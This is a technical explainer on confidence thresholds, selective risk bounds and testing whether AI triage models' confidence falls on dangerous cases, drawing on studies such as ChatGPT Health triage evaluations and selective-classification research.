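The error rate a team reads off its curve is an estimate from a limited sample, and it tends to be too low if the team tried many thresholds and kept the one that looked best. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method corrects for both problems. It takes *m* labelled cases, a target error rate, and *δ*, the small probability of a wrong guarantee that the team will tolerate.

1. Sort the cases by score and try a threshold in the middle.
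2. Count the accepted cases, *n*, and the errors among them, *e*. Find the error rate *b* at which a sample of *n* cases would contain *e* errors or fewer with probability *δ*/*k*, where *k* is the number of thresholds the method will try.
3. If *b* is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more cases. Otherwise raise it.
4. Repeat until the search has tried *k* thresholds. Each step halves the range, so *k* is the base-2 logarithm of *m*, rounded up.

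In symbols, *b* is the solution of

Σ C(*n*, *j*) *b^j* (1 − *b*)^(*n* − *j*) = *δ*/*k*, summed from *j* = 0 to *e*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* cases from *n*. When there are no errors, this reduces to (1 − *b*)^*n* = *δ*/*k*, which shows how much data a guarantee requires. Suppose a team has 5,000 labelled cases and sets *δ* = 0.001, so that *k* = 13. It then needs 943 accepted cases without a single error to show that selective risk is at most 1%. If it had fixed one threshold in advance, it would need 688.

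The true selective risk does not exceed the bound with probability at least 1 − *δ*. This holds for any confidence score, although a bad score may leave the bound well above the target. The guarantee requires the labelled cases and the future cases to be independent draws from the same distribution. Geifman and El-Yaniv split each dataset at random, so the assumption was reasonable in their tests. If a new outbreak, a new referral route or a change in the intake form makes a clinic's future patients differ from its past ones, the bound no longer applies. The Alan Turing Institute guide recommends monitoring and adjusting thresholds for this reason. Conformal routing offers related guarantees under a similar assumption.

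The bound also covers only selective risk, so it can hold while the system misses most of the emergencies it handles automatically. Geifman and El-Yaniv leave full control of false-positive and false-negative rates to later work.

### Where thresholds work, and how badly they transfer

Thresholds are most useful when the model splits its probability between answers. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) tested this in September 2026 on a commercial model called JEV, using 6,020 multiple-choice questions from ten datasets. JEV returns a probability for each available answer in a single step instead of writing text, so it needs little enough compute to act as a filter in front of larger systems.

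On WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about biology knowledge that could assist misuse, the model answered 85.2% correctly. When the researchers set aside the 40% of questions on which it was least confident, its accuracy on the rest was 97.1%. These figures imply that the excluded questions contained about 88% of the errors. On WMDP-Cyber, the equivalent set for computer security, accuracy rose from 63.4% to 78.9%, and the excluded questions contained about 65% of the errors. This confidence score would help a team greatly in reducing ordinary mistakes.

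The score also helped to decide where to use more computation. JEV's answers depended partly on the order of the options. Its answers to 37.4% of WMDP-Cyber questions varied across four orders, compared with 9.2% across four identical requests. Averaging the probabilities over the four orders raised accuracy from 63.3% to 67.1%. Doing this only for the 40% of questions with the lowest confidence raised accuracy to 67.0%, compared with 64.8% for the same number of questions chosen at random.

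The same audit shows why a team should not reuse one task's threshold for another. The table gives the error rate among answers with a top probability of at least 0.9.

| Dataset | Error rate at 0.9 or above | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SeqQA (biological sequences) | 0.0% | 0–5% |
| WMDP-Bio | 3.9% | 3–5% |
| WMDP-Cyber | 7.5% | 6–10% |
| LitQA2 (scientific literature) | 38.1% | 21–59% |
| CloningScenarios (laboratory cloning) | 50.0% | 9–91% |

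The LitQA2 figure comes from only 21 answers and the CloningScenarios figure from even fewer, so neither is precise. Yet even the lower end of the LitQA2 interval is about five times the error rate on WMDP-Bio. For the same model and score, a threshold of 0.9 that looked safe on one kind of biology question would have been unsafe on another.

Each question in the audit has one correct answer, and a wrong answer harms nobody. The audit therefore supports using thresholds to find likely errors, but it does not test whether confidence drops for extreme cases.

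### A stream of 10,000 cases

An invented example shows how a threshold can improve the average while missing most of the dangerous cases. Suppose a system receives 10,000 cases:

- 9,000 are clear, and the model is wrong on 45 of them;
- 900 are ambiguous, and it is wrong on 270;
- 100 are look-alike cases, and it is wrong on all of them.

Without a threshold, the system makes 415 errors, an error rate of 4.15%. Suppose a threshold of 0.90 refers all the ambiguous cases and 10 of the look-alike cases, and raising it to 0.99 refers another 3,000 clear cases and 15 look-alike cases.

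| | No threshold | 0.90 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases referred | 0 | 910 | 3,925 |
| Coverage | 100% | 90.9% | 60.75% |
| Errors among accepted cases | 415 | 135 | 75–120 |
| Selective risk | 4.15% | 1.49% | 1.23–1.98% |
| Look-alike cases accepted | 100 | 90 | 75 |
| Sensitivity to look-alike cases | 0% | 10% | 25% |

The ranges in the last column depend on how many of the 45 clear errors are among the 3,000 extra referrals.

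The lower threshold refers 9% of cases and removes all 270 errors on the ambiguous ones, which reduces the selective risk. But it still accepts 90 of the 100 look-alike cases, which now account for two thirds of the remaining errors, up from about a quarter before. Picking 910 cases at random would have caught about nine look-alike cases, and the threshold catches 10, so the score is hardly better than chance at finding them.

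Raising the threshold to 0.99 adds 3,015 referrals and catches 15 more look-alike cases, or 201 referrals per case caught. That may be worthwhile if a missed case means a death and a review takes five minutes. But referring the same number of cases at random from those that passed at 0.90 would have caught about 30. Selective risk may even rise, because so many of the added referrals are clear cases that the model answered correctly.

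In this example, the higher threshold does worse than chance because the model is assumed to be more confident about look-alike cases than about many clear ones. If confidence scores for look-alike cases were distributed like those for clear cases, the higher threshold would catch about 30 of the look-alikes, and it would catch more if their scores were lower. The team has to measure how the two sets of scores compare in its own model.

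A change in the incoming cases can break a guarantee. In the same example, suppose that 100 more look-alike cases arrive the following month, with the same mix of scores, and nothing else changes. At a threshold of 0.90, the system now accepts 9,180 cases and makes 225 errors, so selective risk rises from 1.49% to 2.45%. If the team had established a 2% bound using the first month's data, the system would now exceed it, although neither the model nor the threshold has changed.

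### When the average improves and a subgroup does not

Real models also show this pattern. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested confidence thresholds on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. Each contained a misleading cue that usually went with the correct label. The researchers divided each dataset into groups by label and cue, and tracked each group's accuracy as they raised the threshold. Average accuracy improved on all five, but the group with the lowest accuracy before any referral did much worse.

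The medical dataset, CheXpert-device, contains chest X-rays in which the model must detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung. A model can learn to look for the chest drain that treats the condition, or for another support device, as with the collapsed lungs in the study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues. Models tended to do worst on patients who had an effusion but no device, and who may therefore be untreated.

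As the threshold rose, accuracy for these patients sometimes increased slightly and sometimes fell. The same researchers write on the Stanford AI Lab blog that it never gained more than 10 points, except at low coverages where too few cases remained for a reliable estimate. These patients accounted for 5,467 of the 112,100 training images. Jones and colleagues had selected the training images so that the presence of a device matched the diagnosis in 90% of them, which made the misleading cue stronger than in the original collection. The result shows what can happen when a model relies on such a cue, but the effect may be smaller in an ordinary hospital dataset.

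On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour, accuracy for the worst group, usually blond men, fell as the threshold rose. Blond men were rare in the training data, and the model was more likely to be wrong about them when it was more confident. On MultiNLI, a language task about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy in the worst group rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered only half the cases, but accuracy in the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%. Using Monte Carlo dropout scores instead of the top probability gave similar results.

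Jones and colleagues explain these results with the margin. The margin of a case is the model's confidence if its answer is right, and minus the confidence if its answer is wrong. A confident error therefore has a large negative margin, and an uncertain answer of either kind has a margin near zero. A threshold *τ* refers the cases with margins between −*τ* and *τ*. The accuracy that remains is

accuracy = share above *τ* / (share above *τ* + share below −*τ*).

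Raising the threshold removes cases from the middle of the distribution, leaving a tail of correct answers and a tail of errors. Accuracy rises if the tail of errors shrinks proportionally faster, which happens when the distribution is bell-shaped and centred above zero. If the centre is below zero, accuracy falls. The table shows this for two invented groups whose margins follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Jones and colleagues measure confidence as half the log-odds of the top category, so with two categories a threshold of 1 corresponds to a probability of about 88%.

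| | Centre of margins | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy, threshold of 1 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most patients | 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| Subgroup with a misleading cue | −0.5 | 31% | 18% | 38% |

If the subgroup is small, the overall figures will look like the first row. Jones and colleagues prove that for a wide class of symmetric margin distributions, including the normal, raising the threshold always helps a group whose accuracy starts at 50% or more and always harms one that starts lower. This fits the CelebA result, where the worst group started below 50%. In the X-ray data the worst group started above 50%, but its margins were skewed towards confident errors, so the theorem does not apply and accuracy could rise or fall.

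The researchers also compared each threshold with an imaginary router that accepts the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but distributes them without regard to group. If the worst group's margins follow the same suitably regular distribution as everyone else's, only shifted lower, the real threshold never does better for that group than the imaginary router. The margins in the X-ray data came close to this pattern, and the threshold did substantially worse than the router for the worst group at every level.

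In the limiting case, the model is wrong on every look-alike case. All their margins are negative, so accuracy on the ones the system accepts is zero at every threshold, and raising the threshold only reduces how many it accepts.

Jones and colleagues found a partial remedy in group DRO, a training method that minimises the loss on whichever group is doing worst. It brought the groups' accuracies closer together before any referral, and thresholds then improved accuracy in the worst group on all five datasets. The method needs a group label for every training case, so a hospital can use it for chest drains once it knows that drains are a problem, but not for a danger that nobody has noticed.

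### Why recalibration does not fix the ranking

One response to a model that is confidently wrong is to recalibrate it, adjusting its scores to match how often it is right. Suppose the model is right on 95% of the cases it scores at 0.99, but only 80% of those it scores at 0.90. A simple recalibration replaces 0.99 with 0.95 and 0.90 with 0.80, and adjusts the scores in between accordingly. This change is monotone, meaning that it keeps cases in the same order by score.

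A threshold of 0.90 on the old scores therefore refers the same cases as a threshold of 0.80 on the new scores. The risk-coverage curve does not change, because it depends only on the order in which the system accepts cases. In the stream of 10,000 cases, the team could lower every score to match the observed accuracy, but to catch 15 more look-alike cases with the same score, it would still have to refer 3,000 more clear ones.

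Recalibration helps a team that sets its threshold from costs. If the model is right only 85% of the time when its confidence is 0.95, the clinic with an error cost of £100 expects to lose £5 on such a case but loses £15 on average. After recalibration, Chow's rule gives the right threshold for the average case at each score. A team that chooses its threshold from the risk-coverage curve gets the same benefit without recalibrating.

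A team should find out what its confidence score means before setting a threshold on it. The JEV service, for example, returns a "confidence" figure that Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares found to be a rescaled top probability, which is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. Rescaling preserves the order of the scores if every question has the same number of options, but otherwise the same threshold corresponds to different probabilities. A confidence of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of 0.925 on a question with four options and 0.95 on one with two. The rescaled figure also matched accuracy less closely, with an average calibration error of 0.091, compared with 0.034 for the probability itself.

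Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far a score falls short of a perfect ranking, which would place every correct answer above every wrong one. In the invented stream, the model is right on 9,585 cases, so a router with a perfect ranking could automate all of them without error. The threshold of 0.90 accepts only 9,090 cases, and the model is wrong on 135 of them. Rabanser and Papernot trace such gaps to five sources: outcomes that nobody could predict from the input, a model too weak for the task, ranking errors, sampling noise, and a last group that includes imperfect training and changes in the data. In their experiments, temperature scaling improved calibration but not ranking.

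Temperature scaling is a common recalibration method that divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. It can occasionally change how cases rank by confidence when there are three or more categories, but not when there are two. In a made-up example, one case has probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and another has 0.58, 0.42 and almost zero. Dividing the raw scores by 2 changes the top probabilities to 0.46 and 0.54, so the second case now ranks higher. This may help explain why earlier studies disagree. Rabanser and Papernot cite one study that found temperature scaling could improve selective prediction, and another that argued calibration could make it worse.

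A larger improvement requires a score that uses more information about each case. Rabanser and Papernot found that recalibration methods with access to the model's internal features could improve the ranking, whereas methods that only rescaled the final score had little effect. Rabanser also obtained better rankings by comparing a network's predictions at different points in its training (*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, doctoral thesis, 2025). Both approaches can separate cases that the original score mixed together, but only if the model represents them differently. If ten emergencies and 990 routine cases have the same representation, any score computed from it will be the same for all 1,000.

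## Testing whether confidence falls on dangerous cases

A risk-coverage curve pools every kind of error, so it cannot show how a model scores the few cases that matter most. Measuring this requires a test made of extreme cases. Several recent studies of medical triage show how the design of such a test affects its result. One of them compared confidence with accuracy directly, as did a study of a model that predicts kidney injury.

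### Building the test

The team should define the dangerous error before it runs the model, because a definition written afterwards tends to fit whatever the model did. For a triage system, the definition might be "advises waiting a day or more when the patient needs treatment within hours".

The team then collects extreme cases from past records and incident reports, or asks experts to write them, and pairs each with a routine twin that shares its visible features but lacks the fact that makes it dangerous. The asthma patient's twin could be someone who has also wheezed for 12 hours but got full relief from one use of the inhaler. Without twins, low confidence on the extreme cases is hard to interpret, because the model might be equally unsure about everyone with asthma. At least two experts should label all the cases without seeing the model's answers, and the team should separately report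 the cases where the experts disagree.

The model processes every case with the same prompt and answer format as in real use. The team records each answer and any available confidence scores, then calculates the share of dangerous errors with confidence above the threshold. The table shows invented results for 100 pairs and a threshold of 0.90.

| | Extreme cases | Routine twins |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 100 | 100 |
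| Model answers "routine" | 40 (wrong) | 90 (right) |
| Of those, score of 0.90 or more | 30 | 72 |
| Share that passes the threshold | 75% | 80% |

The threshold stops a quarter of the dangerous errors, but it also stops a fifth of the correct answers on the twins. The score therefore hardly distinguishes the two groups, and 30 of the 100 extreme cases get through without review. The score would have been very useful if the threshold had stopped 90% of the dangerous errors and still only a fifth of the correct answers.

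Changing details that should make no difference, such as the patient's insurance status, is also a useful check. If the confidence score falls as much after one of these changes as it does from a twin to its extreme case, the model is probably reacting to the wording and not to the danger.

### How many cases a clean result needs

A test may find no dangerous errors above the threshold, but the true rate could still be greater than zero. If the true rate is *p* and the *n* extreme cases are independent, the probability of a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

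(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. This is the case of Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound with no observed errors, one threshold fixed in advance, and *δ* = 0.05.

| Claim about the rate of misses | Extreme cases needed, with no miss |
|---|---|
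| Below 10% | 29 |
| Below 5% | 59 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |

One miss raises the number of extreme cases needed to claim "below 5%" from 59 to 93. The twins do not count towards these numbers.

The cases also have to be independent, so repeated runs of one case don't count as separate cases. In a supplementary test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health gave 128 responses about textbook emergencies and under-triaged none of them. With 128 independent cases, the upper bound on the under-triage rate would be about 2.3%. But the responses were about variants of only four emergencies, and if each emergency counts as one case, the bound is 53%. The result is therefore good evidence about those four conditions but weak evidence about emergencies in general.

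Even 59 independent cases support a claim only about the population they came from. If 50 of them are strokes, the result is weak evidence about asthma. Cases that experts write are also not a random sample of future patients, so the bound is best applied to the kinds of danger the experts had in mind.

### What the ChatGPT Health study measured

For their main test, Ramaswamy and colleagues used 30 clinical scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They submitted each of the resulting 60 vignettes, or short patient descriptions, in 16 variants. The variants differed in the patient's race and sex, in whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, and in whether the vignette included a remark such as a friend's reassurance. This produced 960 responses in January 2026.

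Half the vignettes had a single correct answer. The table shows how often ChatGPT Health gave it.

| Correct answer | Vignettes | Responses | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), the product under-triaged the patient, advising them to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It was most accurate in the middle of the triage scale. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it is biased towards moderate answers, possibly because extreme cases are underrepresented in the training data.

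The 51.6% figure is based on two scenarios, the asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a buildup of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin).

| Under-triaged responses | With measurements | Symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. In the ketoacidosis case, all five errors occurred when the description included laboratory results. The results were only moderately abnormal, and some explanations called them reassuring or the condition mild. Across both scenarios, under-triage was 56.2% with measurements and 46.9% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Measurements clearly helped for patients who could safely stay at home, cutting over-triage (advice more urgent than the patient needs) from 95.3% to 34.4%.

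Other studies do not consistently find a pull towards the middle. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 763 of the chatbots' 786 errors were over-triage. On emergencies, their answers were on average only 0.06 urgency levels from the correct one. The chatbots ranked the patients by urgency similarly and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between categories.

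*AcuityBench* (2026) also found a trade-off between under-triage and over-triage. Of the models it compared, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate of under-triage but a relatively high rate of over-triage, while GPT-5-mini had the lowest rate of over-triage but missed urgent cases more often. ChatGPT Health was running on a version of GPT-5-mini when Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it, so its mistakes may partly reflect that model's threshold for calling a case urgent.

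The study also tested a separate safeguard, a banner that directs users to a crisis line. In one case, a patient with suicidal thoughts had considered a method. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the description gave only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it added normal laboratory results. Those results should make no difference, since a normal blood test does not make suicidal thoughts less dangerous.

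Across seven such scenarios, each in two versions, the banner appeared for only four of the 14 vignettes. Three scenarios described active suicidal thoughts with a method in mind, and the banner appeared for only one of their six vignettes. It appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method. A team can test any other warning signal, including a confidence score, in the same way.

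The study's prompt required a confidence figure with every answer, so the study could have shown whether confidence fell on the 33 dangerous errors. Ramaswamy and colleagues call calibration at clinical extremes a target for engineers but do not report confidence by level of urgency. They deposited the responses in Zenodo, a public archive, so others should be able to make the comparison, though it would cover only two kinds of emergency.

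### How the answer format changes the count

Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested whether the 51.6% figure would hold for other models and answer formats. They gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google one variant of each of the 60 vignettes, in which the patient was a white man and there was no added remark or obstacle to care. They used the original prompt and three alternatives that kept the medical facts the same. The table gives the results for all the vignettes and for the four emergencies.

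| Format | Correct, all vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer as a letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, answer in free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style message, answer in free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style message, answer as a letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

With the original prompt, eight of the 48 responses under-triaged the patient, all in the symptoms-only asthma case. The models sent every ketoacidosis patient to the emergency department, with or without laboratory results. Their under-triage rate is not directly comparable with ChatGPT Health's 51.6%, which covers 16 variants of each vignette. On the single variant that Fraile Navarro and colleagues used, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one emergency out of four. For the symptoms-only asthma case, this variant was the only one of the 16 that ChatGPT Health sent to the emergency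 department.

The 50% rate in free text comes largely from how the answers were scored. Two language models assigned each answer to one of the four urgency levels based on its main recommendation. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones now, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. For asthma without measurements, it was to be seen within hours. The scale has no level between "within 24–48 hours" and "emergency department now", so the two models often assigned this same-day advice to the less urgent level.

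In 34 of the 48 free-text responses about emergencies, the model also made its advice to escalate conditional on information it did not have, such as a reading the patient had yet to take. A chatbot in real use could wait for the patient's reply, but the test scored the first message as final. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend letting the model ask questions and giving it scripted answers before scoring its advice.

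Their earlier experiment found the opposite effect of format. They wrote their own asthma case and ran it 25 times per model in each format. When required to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in four runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. In free text, both recommended it in all 25. Two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a related study of smaller open models, examined features inside the networks that respond to medical content. In one model, three of these features responded almost equally to the patient's description in both formats. Fraile Navarro and colleagues report that the features were inactive when the model chose its answer letter, which suggests that the format affects how the model answers more than how it reads the case.

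Because each format produced new answers, these experiments cannot fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how the judges scored it. They also tested models through a programming interface rather than testing ChatGPT Health itself. But they show that 51.6% is not a general failure rate for AI triage. A team that tests its model with multiple-choice letters and then deploys it as a chatbot has tested a different system from the one it deploys. The model's confidence scores may also change with the format.

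In every format, at most four of the 12 answers to the symptoms-only asthma case sent the patient to the emergency department. The physician who audited the answers doubted that the case was labeled correctly. Most of the headline result disappears if the label is wrong, but if it is right, six different models tend to miss a dangerous case.

### Lenient scoring can hide missed emergencies

The free-text results show how scoring can make advice look more or less dangerous than it is. *IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) tested three models on 200 synthetic patients with fever, based on statistics from 19 primary health centres in Nigeria. The models had to choose between treating the patient at the centre, referring them the same day and referring them immediately. Half the patients needed immediate referral.

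An earlier version of the benchmark counted a response to an emergency as safe unless the model chose to treat the patient at the centre. By that measure, all three models had a sensitivity of 100%. When Gabriel and Olawuyi counted only immediate referrals, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B still scored 100%, but Llama 3.1 8B fell to 23% because it had assigned 77 of the 100 emergencies to the middle category. The resulting delay in referral could be fatal for a patient with bacterial meningitis or severe sepsis.

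High sensitivity can also hide excessive caution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose immediate referral for 85% of the patients who needed same-day rather than immediate referral, and it kept only 52.5% of the mild cases at the centre. A rule that refers everyone immediately would also have a sensitivity of 100%. When Gabriel and Olawuyi set a very high penalty for missed emergencies and a low one for unnecessary referrals, that rule had a lower expected penalty than any of the three models. A test should therefore report errors in both directions.

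Hospital triage scales have the same problem. The Emergency Severity Index (ESI) runs from 1, for patients who need immediate life-saving treatment, to 5. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) found that five language models came within one level of the recorded level for more than 82% of patients. Yet Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate of them, assigned 78% of the level 1 patients to level 2, which counts as correct under a score that accepts answers within one level.

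Whether a one-level error is dangerous depends on how long the patient can wait. Same-day care may be enough for one patient and far too late for another. A team can avoid much of this difficulty by recording how soon the model advises care and comparing that time with a limit experts set for each case.

### Confidence on severe errors

*ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) compared models' confidence on severe under-triage with their confidence on correct answers. Language models played the clinician and the patient in 4,041 triage conversations based on real emergency-department records. A checking step linked the medical facts in each conversation to its source record.

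In the test of triage decisions, eleven models read the same completed conversations from 1,013 visits. Each model scored all five ESI levels. The level with the highest score was its answer, and that score served as its confidence. Zhu and colleagues defined severe under-triage as assigning level 4 or 5 to a patient whose recorded level was 1 or 2.

The models under-triaged 33.7% to 62.1% of visits by at least one level. For most models with enough severe errors to compare, average confidence on those errors was similar to or higher than on correct answers. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident on severe errors than on correct answers. They under-triaged 37.3% and 41.3% of visits, respectively, but their errors spanned multiple levels less often than those of several open models.

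This is the most direct evidence on whether confidence falls on dangerous cases, and the result varies by model. A confidence threshold might therefore catch some severe errors by GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 but fail with another model on the same patients, so a team that replaces its model has to repeat the test.

For this comparison, Zhu and colleagues plot average confidence, which does not show how many errors a threshold would catch because an average can hide a group of very confident errors. As a hypothetical example, a model might make ten severe errors, five with a confidence of 0.98 and five with 0.50. The average is 0.74, which may be well below the model's average on correct answers, but a threshold of 0.90 would still accept half of the errors.

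Zhu and colleagues excluded models with fewer than ten severe errors from their count. Ten is a sensible minimum for comparing averages, but too few to establish that a threshold works. Even if all ten errors scored below the threshold, the true share of severe errors above it could still be as high as 26%.

For a router, it would be more useful to compare only cases where the model gave the same answer. When a model answers "level 4", the router has to distinguish patients who belong there from emergencies the model has missed. The correct answers in this study cover all five levels, so if a model is generally less confident when it answers "level 4", its average confidence will be lower on severe errors even if its confidence score cannot separate them from correct level 4 answers.

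The definition of a severe error also affects which models look safe. MedGemma-1.5-4B, a small model trained for medicine, never assigned level 4 or 5, so it could not make a severe error, but it under-triaged 40.5% of the visits. Its average confidence on correct answers was only 0.451, so a threshold of 0.90 would probably refer most of its cases.

Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the records. This test treats the level that hospital staff recorded as correct, but staff often assign too much urgency. Zhu and colleagues cite a study of more than five million emergency visits that classified 32.2% of recorded levels as wrong, but only 3.3% as too low. A model that confidently disagrees with the record may therefore sometimes be right. Mistakes in the records should matter less for severe errors, which require a difference of at least two levels, but experts would have to review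 those cases to measure the effect.

### Stated confidence that barely changes

A confidence score can also fail by being almost the same for every case. In *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026) asked Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model, to predict acute kidney injury from the records of 300 hospital patients and to state its confidence between 0 and 1. Some prompts also included four solved examples, the features that another model identified as most important for the patient, or both.

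| Prompt | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Patient record only | 49.0% | 0.856 |
| With important features | 52.0% | 0.856 |
| With solved examples | 68.3% | 0.937 |
| With both | 75.3% | 0.939 |

Adding the important features to the solved examples raised accuracy by seven percentage points but barely changed confidence, which depended mainly on whether the prompt contained solved examples.

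The model in the first row performed worse than its accuracy suggests, because about half the patients had kidney injury and it identified none of them. Its scores are consistent with answering "no injury" for everyone, and its average confidence was nearly 86%. A confidence threshold of 0.80 could have accepted most or all of these missed diagnoses, while a threshold of 0.90 might have referred nearly every patient.

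Dasula and colleagues conclude that stated confidence carries no information about whether the model is right. This is slightly too strong for the prompt with solved examples, where the AUROC for ranking correct answers above wrong ones was 0.533, slightly better than chance but still close to useless. The study is a work in progress on one small model and one task, and it did not test the probabilities the model assigned to its answers, so it cannot show that this holds for confidence scores in general. The results for GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 in *ELICITED* suggest that larger models can do better, even with self-reported confidence.

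A score that drew on a second model worked better. Dasula and colleagues had also trained XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, to predict kidney injury from the same records. They compared the features that each model treated as important, then used this comparison and both models' confidence to predict whether the language model was right. The AUROC rose to 0.71. This method requires a second model trained on the team's own data.

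### Searching for confident errors nobody listed

A test of known dangers cannot reveal a danger that nobody thought to include. Reviewers will eventually find some of these missing dangers by checking random cases above the confidence threshold, but this is slow when errors are rare. If one in 1,000 of those cases is a dangerous error, a reviewer has to read about 1,000 cases to find each one.

Alternatively, the team can pay people to find the errors. It gives clinicians, fraud investigators or moderators access to the model and asks them to write realistic cases that the model gets wrong with a confidence score above the threshold. An independent expert checks each case, because otherwise contributors could earn money from impossible cases or wrong labels. The team should pay more for a new kind of error than for another example of a known one, which encourages contributors to explore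 and discourages them from submitting small variations of the same case.

A team with many past cases can search them in stages. It groups the accepted cases by their features, has experts review a few from each group, and then has them review more cases from the groups where errors appeared. In an invented example, a system has accepted 10,000 cases, which the team divides into 40 groups of 250. Sixty of the cases are dangerous errors, and 50 of those are in one group. A random review of 400 cases would find between two and three errors on average. If experts instead review five cases from each group, they have about a two-in-three chance of finding an error in the bad group. If they find one, reviewing 200 more cases from that group would reveal about 40 more errors.

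This works only if the errors are concentrated in some groups. Grouping cases by the model's own internal features may not concentrate them. It did for Oakden-Rayner and colleagues on chest X-rays, but not on bone and joint images. The team should therefore also try grouping cases by the original records or by another model's features.

A search for errors can also start with the cases on which two models disagree. In the kidney study, with solved examples in the prompt, the language model was wrong about 95 of the 300 patients. It disagreed with XGBoost about 60 patients and was wrong about 51 of them, whereas a random selection of 60 would include about 19 errors. These errors would have been hard to find from the language model's stated confidence, which was nearly the same for every patient.

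The other 44 errors would have stayed hidden because both models gave the same wrong answer. The gain also came from the second model being more accurate than the first and trained on different data. Two language models trained on similar text may share more of their mistakes, as the asthma case suggests.

Cases found through any of these searches should not go into an estimate of the error rate, because the searchers deliberately picked cases the model got wrong. The team can instead use them to identify a kind of danger, then collect new cases of that kind, with routine twins, and run the test again to measure how often the model misses them and with what confidence.

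## Adding a score for distance from the training data

A distance score can make the router refer an unfamiliar case even when the model is confident. When chemists predict the properties of compounds, they similarly limit each model to an "applicability domain". How well the score works depends on the representation in which the team measures distance, and look-alike cases are by definition close to routine ones in that representation.

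### The main scores

Most distance scores use the list of numbers that a neural network computes just before its final layer. These numbers are the case's features, written *h(x)* here.

The Mahalanobis distance compares *h(x)* with the average features of each training category:

*D²(x)* = min over *c* of (*h(x)* − *μ(c)*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*h(x)* − *μ(c)*).

Here *μ(c)* is the average for category *c*. The covariance matrix *Σ* records how much each feature varies in the training data and how each pair varies together. Its inverse gives less weight to differences in directions where training cases vary more. The score flags a case that is far from every category's average, relative to normal variation. A team can set the threshold at the 95th percentile of distances for held-out routine cases, and so refer 5% of routine cases.

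The nearest-neighbour distance is

*d(x)* = ‖*h(x)* − *h(x₍ₖ₎)*‖,

where *x₍ₖ₎* is the *k*-th closest training case and ‖·‖ is ordinary straight-line distance. It flags cases in sparsely populated regions, including a gap between two clusters of the same category, where the Mahalanobis distance may be small because the gap is near the average. If *k* is 1, a single similar training case makes a new case look familiar, even if that training case is itself an oddity or has the wrong label. A larger *k* reduces this risk.

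A team can measure an input's distance from the training data using features from a network other than the model being checked. Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025), in *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, accepted an image classifier's answer only if enough training images lay within a set distance of the new image. They scored each version by how much of the possible gain in accuracy it achieved, averaged over a range of coverages. The choice of features made a large difference for one classifier under the same acceptance rule. Its score on held-out images was 0.45 with features from a network trained on 142 million unlabelled images, but 0.19 with features from a small network trained on ImageNet's labels.

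The energy score uses the raw numbers *z(k)* that the classifier computes for each category:

*E(x)* = −log Σ exp(*z(k)*).

The energy score flags inputs for which all the raw numbers are low. Softmax probabilities don't show this because they depend only on the differences between the raw numbers. Suppose one input has raw numbers of 10, 5 and 5, and another has 2, −3 and −3. Both get a top probability of 98.7%, but their energies are about −10 and −2, so a suitable threshold would refer only the second. The energy score is not strictly a distance, and it cannot use any feature that the final layer ignores.

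A density model estimates *p(x)*, the probability density of an input under the training distribution, and flags inputs for which it is low. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object that this considers only the training distribution. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input comes from another distribution also depends on how common such inputs are in that distribution.

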